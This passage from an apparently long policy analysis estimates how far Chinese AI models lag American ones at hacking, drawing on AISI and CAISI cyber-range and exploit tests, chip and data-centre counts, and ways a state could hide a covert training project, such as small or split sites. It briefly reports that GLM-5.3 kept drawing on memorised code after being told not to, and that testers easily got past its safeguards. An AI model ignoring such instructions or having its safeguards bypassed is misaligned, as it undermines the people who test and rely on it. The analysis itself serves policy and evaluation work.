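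The figures are also less impressive than they look. The validated flaws are about 3% of the total, though the others are not necessarily false, because the authorities may not have checked them. Anthropic's open-source scan has much stronger support, since reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed about 90% of the serious findings they examined. 360 revealed that it had a system and gave a rough idea of its strength, but did not let independent foreign testers try it. Benincasa judged that 360 did not yet equal Mythos, which is a more cautious assessment than the company's publicity.

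360's earlier conduct suggests it would keep the flaws themselves secret. In 2017 Zhou criticised Chinese hackers who revealed flaws at foreign competitions, and argued that such knowledge should stay in China. The government soon stopped researchers from attending those competitions. At a new Chinese contest in 2018, a 360 researcher won the top prize for a way to take over an iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that unnamed American officials had concluded that Chinese intelligence used the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw. The researcher denied involvement.

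So 360 can boast about its system and still keep its most valuable findings for the state. A public claim by a Chinese company shows that Beijing tolerates companies saying that a capability exists, but outsiders can learn little from it about what the company has given the state.

### If a Chinese laboratory built a model like Mythos

The laboratory might publish the model's parameters. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have built their reputations largely on open-weight models, and releasing one this capable would bring them users and prestige worldwide. It would also fully disclose the capability, because anyone could test the model. But Chinese hospitals and ministries run unpatched software too, and criminals could use the model to attack them. Beijing would have good reason to ask for a delay or a version with weaker hacking skills.

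In a restricted release like Anthropic's, the laboratory would announce the model but give access only to selected Chinese companies and agencies. Outsiders would learn that the model existed but would have to rely on the laboratory's own test results. 360 has already done something similar.

Chinese law makes it easy for a laboratory to hand a model to the state without announcing it. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret. But the laboratory would have to explain to investors, staff and customers why a large and expensive training run had produced nothing to sell. It could more easily hand over a version it had adapted for hacking while continuing to sell the general one.

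The laboratory could also give the state early access and release the model later. This seems the most likely course, because it gives the security services a head start and only delays the laboratory's release. The United States has a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic has promised US agencies expanded early access to important models. If a Chinese laboratory finished a model in January, gave it to the Ministry of State Security and published it in July, outsiders who relied on release dates would put China six months further behind than it was.

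Beijing might encourage an announcement if it wanted to deter the United States or strengthen its position in talks on AI, but it would have more reason to keep the model and its findings secret if it expected a crisis over Taiwan.

### Do Chinese laboratories publish their best models?

On one view, Chinese laboratories would disclose such a capability, and a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would soon be public knowledge. The laboratories compete with one another and with American companies, so a firm that hides its best model loses customers. They also have less computing power than their American rivals, so a separate secret model would take scarce chips away from the products that bring in revenue. The company 360 was eager to claim a rival to Mythos, which fits this view, since a company under strict orders to stay silent would be unlikely to advertise one.

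On the other view, the published models are the ones the Chinese state is content to let others see. The reporting rule, the treatment of Alibaba and the ban on foreign competitions all show that the government treats software flaws as a national resource. It would be odd for it to ignore a model that can find them. The December case also weakens the argument that commercial companies cannot keep such capabilities secret. If VandeHei's sources are right, at least three American companies with strong commercial motives told their government about a major advance, and it stayed secret for months.

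Both views can be partly right, because the evidence on secrecy mostly concerns security flaws, while the evidence on openness concerns general models. A laboratory can publish a strong general model while a security firm or a ministry trains a version of it for hacking and keeps everything it finds secret. An open-weight release makes this easier, because the ministry doesn't need the laboratory's help. How far the state could improve on the published model depends on its chips, specialists and access to unreleased models.

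A separate secret project well ahead of every Chinese company is less plausible, because it would need many of the same engineers and chips that the companies are competing for. A lead of a few months doesn't require such a project, since it can come from early access and special training.

### Other capable states

Britain and Canada have published procedures similar to the VEP. Canada's signals-intelligence agency, CSE, considers whether a software maker is able and willing to fix a flaw, and whether an ally supplied the flaw after a similar review. Russia, Israel and North Korea have capable hackers, but none has a well-known public procedure of this kind. Joyce wrote on the White House website in 2017 that many nations withhold every flaw they find and that he knew of none that disclosed them all.

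Close American allies may know much that they cannot publish. Britain's AI Security Institute released its own test results for Mythos Preview, but the NCSC would not say which algorithms the December discovery affected. An ally that learns of a capability through classified channels usually needs permission from the country that shared the information to disclose it. British silence about an American capability is therefore poor evidence that the capability does not exist.

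## What do tests of a rival's released models show?

Chinese laboratories publish the parameters of many of their best models, so foreign governments can download them and measure how well they hack. In such tests in 2026, the best released Chinese models were about four to seven months behind the best released American ones on hacking tasks. This *lag* is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that performs as well. The results are a minimum estimate of the Chinese state's hacking ability, because it may have better models that outsiders haven't seen.

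Two government bodies do most of the public testing: the British AI Security Institute (AISI), whose tests of Mythos Preview were discussed earlier, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

### Short tasks, exploits and whole networks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden "flag" that proves it succeeded. The easiest 18 tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight normally need someone with ten or more years of experience. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

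To test exploit development, CAISI uses ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives both a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it does not have to find the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The test has 16 levels of success, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of these levels that the model achieves across all 41 vulnerabilities.

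To test long attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges such as "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI usually runs each model ten times and records the average step reached, so it can compare models that never finish. But if a model stalls at step 11, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long operation.

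CAISI tries to measure what each model can do at its best. It tested the American models with their companies' external safeguards switched off, and it ran the Chinese models on its own servers.

### From scores to months

CAISI combines the results of many tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. An exam shows how able each student is, but it also shows how hard each question is, because fewer students answer the hard ones correctly. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

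*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

CAISI then computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because it estimates difficulty too, it can compare models given partly different tests.

On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher would solve it 71% of the time (odds of 10 to 4).

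CAISI plots these scores against release dates and fits a straight line through the successive best American models. The lag is the number of months since that line passed the Chinese model's score. For illustration, if the line rose 40 points a month and a new Chinese model scored 160 points below it, the lag would be four months. AISI uses a simpler method. It finds an earlier American model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases.

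A single number for ability works well only if a model that is better at one task tends to be better at the others. In CAISI's results, though, Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 won by 71% to 66% on a set of difficult short tasks. Whether a Chinese model had caught up with "the American frontier" could therefore depend on how many tasks of each type went into the scale.

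### The results of 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported in May that it was about eight months behind the US frontier. That figure is for overall ability, including mathematics and science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI later tested the model's hacking and found that it did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, but worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hackers even when it came out.

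In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time. It scored 21% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and ranked it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the range called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the range once in ten attempts.

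Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The improvement in hacking was large. Anthropic's researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

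Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was criticising it for weak safeguards, so it had a reason to emphasise the dangers of GLM-5.3. But CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

The security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 less impressive when compared with the newest models. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test the firm designed because isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real campaign, where each step depends on earlier ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex, an American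 model from February, had completed none, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have overtaken that model but remained far behind the best American model available in October.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

The most important result came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had matched Anthropic's restricted model on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dated from June. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its parameters in November.

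The new ranges had stronger defences than the older ones. The first, Doing Life, simulates a small company that runs real-time antivirus software on every machine and has disabled weaker login methods, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Both models had the same tools and no internet access, and AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

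*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so.

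Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about one in six sets of ten attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be noticeably better or worse than Mythos 5, and "comparable" means that AISI saw no clear difference. Even so, anyone can now download a Chinese model that can do on these networks roughly what the US government in June considered too sensitive for foreign nationals.

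### Why the lags differ

| Chinese model | Tester | What the lag compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Hacking tests combined | About 4 |
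| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | CAISI | Hacking tests combined | About 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | AISI | Three new ranges | About 4.5 |

The two agencies agree closely when they measure the same thing. For example, both put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking tasks. Most of their disagreement comes from measuring different things. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind is a poor guide to hacking because it is partly based on subjects such as chemistry.

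The lag is also shorter on short tasks than on ranges, possibly because Chinese models in the first half of the year were worse at sustaining a long operation than at solving a single problem. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. But a state that wants to break into a ministry needs a model that can complete the whole operation, so the longer lag on ranges is more relevant to espionage.

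Test set-up has a smaller effect. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment the same month, although CAISI had put the standard error of the first figure at 0.9 points. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about two weeks longer if it were measured using the date the company published the model's parameters instead of the date it first offered the model to users.

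A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind by date, because it matched an American model from February. But it scored less than half as much on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which had come out in April. American models had improved abruptly between February and April. Defenders can use the lag to see how long ago American models were at the Chinese level, and forecasters can use it to guess when the next improvement will spread, but it doesn't measure how much better the best American model is today.

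AISI put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July 2026. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Why the results are a minimum

The Chinese state has at least the capability of the best published model, and there are several reasons why it could have more.

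A developer has each new model for some time before anyone outside can test it. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its parameters for two weeks of safety checks, eWeek reports, so it already had a model much better at hacking than the one foreign agencies could download. Models can also improve quickly between releases. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version that finished the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second range that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

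A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had removed hacking data from the model before releasing the parameters. If this worked, Moonshot could probably make a version that hacks better by putting the data back, and the Chinese state could ask for that version. If it did not work, AISI's result is closer to the model's full ability. Nobody outside Moonshot can easily tell whether it worked, because they would need to test a version trained with the missing data.

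The state could also train a published model further itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, without a new base model. A ministry with enough chips and a good collection of old exploits might achieve a similar improvement in secret.

#### What testers leave undone

Tests rarely show everything a model can do. AISI says that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. Tuning can make a noticeable difference outside hacking too. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher when CAISI gave it a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai.

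An intelligence service could also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that in simulated break-ins, DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own added little to what open-weight models could do, but added a good deal when paired with GLM 5.1. Agencies that test one model at a time would miss this gain.

Repeated attempts help too. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 10% and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of finishing at least once. AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each, so money would hardly limit a state. The risk of detection would limit it more, because each failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders. The test ranges had no defenders.

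#### How scores can be too high

Test scores can also exaggerate a model's ability. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced such code even after Irregular told it not to. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In either case, the model would do worse on a foreign ministry's private software, which it would not have seen in training.

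The results are still useful as a minimum, because the state's best model must be at least as capable as the one tested. But they do not show how often that model would succeed against a real target. A state could have a better model than Kimi K3.1 Pro and still fail to get into a well-defended network.

### How much comes from copying American models?

In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models, a secret Chinese model is less likely to be far ahead of the public ones, because its developer must wait for an American model before copying it.

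The public evidence of distillation consists mostly of allegations. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. This is possible, but the timing is tight because the June restrictions would have left Moonshot less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5 before it released Kimi K3.

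The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the test results fit the accusation of copying. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude would collect many examples of good programming but few of good exploits. Its model would do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. But a model several months behind might also fail at the hardest exploits, so the pattern is weak evidence of copying.

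Later results suggest that Chinese developers can acquire hacking skill in other ways. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, even though Anthropic had never made that model generally available. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, also reports that testers could easily get around GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that Z.ai had not tried very hard to keep the skill out. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

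Kimi K3.1 Pro's success on the ranges is harder to interpret, because distillation could explain part of it. Attacking a network requires planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes, and a model could learn these from an American model's answers to harmless programming questions, without copying any exploits.

Distillation is a reason to doubt that China has a secret model far ahead of the American frontier, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has one a few months ahead of its own public models. A developer can copy a general model as soon as it appears, train the copy privately to hack, and release it later.

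### Estimating the hidden lag

The tests compare release dates, but a state can use a model from the day its developer finishes it. The *internal lead* is the time between those two dates. If the state gets access as soon as the model is ready, its real lag behind the American release is

hidden lag = public lag − internal lead

Nobody has published a good measurement of Chinese laboratories' internal lead, so an estimate needs a range. One month is a reasonable low figure, since a company has to test a model and prepare to offer it to customers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it. Three months is a plausible high figure for an ordinary commercial release. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and released the two models a little over three months apart. If it began the extra training around when it released Kimi K3, it cannot have had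 the finished K3.1 Pro for longer than that before release. Six months would require a deliberate delay, for instance to give the security services a head start.

| Internal lead | Hidden lag if the public lag is 4 months | Hidden lag if the public lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | −2 months | 1 month |

A negative hidden lag means that China had the capability before the American company released its equivalent. Kimi K3.1 Pro's public lag behind Mythos 5 was about 4.5 months. If Moonshot had the model internally for the usual one to three months before releasing it, the hidden lag would be 1.5 to 3.5 months. Moonshot would then have had a model comparable to Mythos 5 sometime between late July and late September.

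A six-month lead would move that date back to April, before Anthropic released Mythos 5. This is possible only if Moonshot had also finished Kimi K3 long before releasing it, because it built the later model from Kimi K3. Moonshot would have lost customers in a crowded market by holding back both models for months, and there is no public sign that it did so. The one-to-three-month range is therefore more likely for Moonshot, but this reasoning can't be applied to a model that a state never intended to release, because there would be no release dates to use.

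American developers also have models that they have not released, and a comparison of the two countries' real capabilities has to count those as well:

real gap = public lag − Chinese internal lead + American internal lead

If companies in both countries hold their models for two months before release, the delays cancel out and the real gap equals the public lag. If American companies hold theirs for four months and Chinese companies for one, a public lag of 4.5 months means a real gap of 7.5 months. An American official who knows what the unreleased American models can do should therefore not conclude from the hidden lag alone that China has nearly caught up. But the shorter hidden lag is what matters for the defences of a hospital or small government that can use only released models.

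## What can be inferred from chips, power and data centres?

Even a model that a state never intends to release needs chips, and chips leave traces in sales records, customs data and satellite images. An outsider can estimate how many chips a country could have, look for the data centres that house them, estimate how many could serve a secret project, and work out what models those chips could train or run. For China, this method gives a useful upper limit on the size of a large secret project. It gives almost no information about a small project, which may be all that hacking requires.

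### Counting the chips

AI chips differ so much in computing power that counting them is misleading. Analysts therefore convert the counts into *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that by April 2025 Chinese buyers had legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Together, these equalled only about 224,000 H100s.

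In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used Epoch AI's data to estimate the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because China had more than 1.12 million H20s alone.

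The figure of 1.12 million seems to leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to count everything:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
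| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total comes from adding up all the low figures and all the high ones, which assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

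By this count China can use about 14% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives about 10%, because it counts only chips that ended up in China. The United States has 72%.

These totals go out of date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But most of the new chips are not Chinese. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of this memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

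A secret factory is also unlikely to distort estimates of how many chips a state has. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a plant able to make leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly. A state can therefore hide where its chips went more easily than it can hide having many more than outsiders estimate.

### Finding the buildings

Outsiders can learn who owns a chip much more easily than where it is. Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's stock to an owner but had located the buildings for only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites.

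Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs large cooling towers, although the building could be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

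Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable only above about 10 MW. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW. Testing the classifier on known data centres also doesn't show how often it would mistake ordinary buildings for data centres. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

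Electricity records could help outsiders find a secret data centre, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Outsiders would also need the records of Chinese utilities, and a secret site could generate its own power.

China has ample data-centre space for a secret project. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 1,000 data centres with over 24,000 MW of capacity, and noted that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. The AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates are in China would need only about 4,000 MW, even if all of them were inefficient Huawei models. The rest of the capacity serves other purposes or is unused. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese AI systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing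 infrastructure is opaque.

Finding a data centre doesn't show who uses it either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, which makes it one of the largest known in China. Epoch AI writes only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

A state could also split a project across sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes research at Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed to train one model across several data centres by a factor of 100. Ten sites of 9 MW each would together hold about 90,000 H100s, and each would be below the 10 MW threshold.

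#### Beijing's military command complex

Even good images leave the purpose of some sites unclear. Beijing Military City, a new command complex in the south-west of the capital, covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that it could conceal a huge AI data centre. The complex's official purpose would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Webster also writes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and that China would try to hide it if it existed.

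The site's size, guards and tunnels are what one would expect of a wartime headquarters, so they hardly make a data centre more likely. A lack of cooling towers would be only weak evidence against one, since the lake could provide cooling instead. But if analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, no image could count against a data centre. A power supply far larger than a headquarters needs would be more informative, as would a record of chip deliveries. Whatever the site's size, its chips would have to come from China's limited stock.

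### How many chips could a secret project have?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million chips that have no known owner. They expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million untraced worldwide, and they treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think a determined state might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult.

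This limit assumes that companies with known chips are not lending them to a secret project. A Chinese company might well do so, because Chinese law requires it to support intelligence work. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which does not track who uses the chips.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, recommends in *AI 2040* that the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of the agreement. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating.

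The group's median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000. Both numbers are high because the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, ten times the total that Koopmanschap and Barten use. With their total of 20.2 million, the range of 0.1% to 1.4% would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the branch's share would be about 50,000. Members of the group had different intuitions about these estimates and remain very uncertain.

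In 2026 there is no such agreement, so China has no inspectors to deceive. It could leave the chips visible and hide only their purpose, which would allow a larger project. But Chinese AI companies are short of chips, and losing some to a secret project would hurt them. A tenth of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would be 180,000, more than at any single Chinese site described here. A secret project using several tens of thousands is more plausible.

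### From megawatts to a training run

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a data centre's computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It identifies the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs and estimates how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling indicates how much power the servers can draw. One part of the campus has nearly identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so the paper excludes it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

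Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) supplies some of the intermediate figures. The table's last row adds an illustrative calculation of what the site could train in 90 days.

| Step | Estimate | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Power that four buildings could supply to servers | 286 MW | Analysts judge the cooling units from above |
| Power if 76% of the racks are occupied | 217 MW | The occupancy rate is for the whole district |
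| Power of the three buildings already running | 170 MW | Analysts infer this from moving fans, water vapour and parked cars |
| Chips in those buildings | 113,000 | Analysts infer the models from Huawei's earlier sales |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 |
| Operations in 90 days of training | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | The chips may work more or less efficiently than assumed |

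The training budget is the number of H100-equivalents, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the number of seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips achieve 30% of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the budget is

81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

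The estimated number of chips already varies by a factor of four. If the achieved share could also be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the budget could range from 0.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶, a factor of nearly eight. The estimate also depends on who made the chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 needs about one, so the same 170 MW could run roughly twice as much computing if Nvidia had made the chips.

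A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The central estimate is therefore enough computation to train a trillion-parameter model on about 31 trillion tokens, or considerably more if only some of the parameters are active at a time, as in many large models. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is, Horinger has more than twice as many chips as such a project needs.

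Horinger has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A secret Chinese project is therefore very unlikely to have beaten the best American models by using more computing power. It could much more plausibly have matched an American model from a few months earlier, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro while competing with other companies for China's chips.

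### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public, and it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, a range that alone can change the result by a factor of eight.

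As a check, Epoch AI estimated how many dealers sell such chips in China and how many chips each sells. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is fairly close to both, but that figure and Epoch AI's dealer estimate both build on the same earlier American study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to the news. News of one alleged plot raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

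Customs records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show who received the chips. A secret project might prefer smuggled chips because the chipmaker's sales records point to another country. But most smuggled chips seem to pass through dealers who are fairly easy for journalists to find because they want customers.

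Chips rented abroad are an even larger unknown. None of the four big American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's access to foreign clouds will grow from the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

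ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that this delay should not prevent training, and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delay, at least when all the chips are at one foreign site, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another.

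A foreign data centre is still a poor place for secret state work, because its owner could inspect the machines or switch them off. A state is more likely to use one indirectly. A company could train an ordinary commercial model abroad and give it to the state, or move its commercial work abroad and free up chips at home.

### Stolen models and better methods

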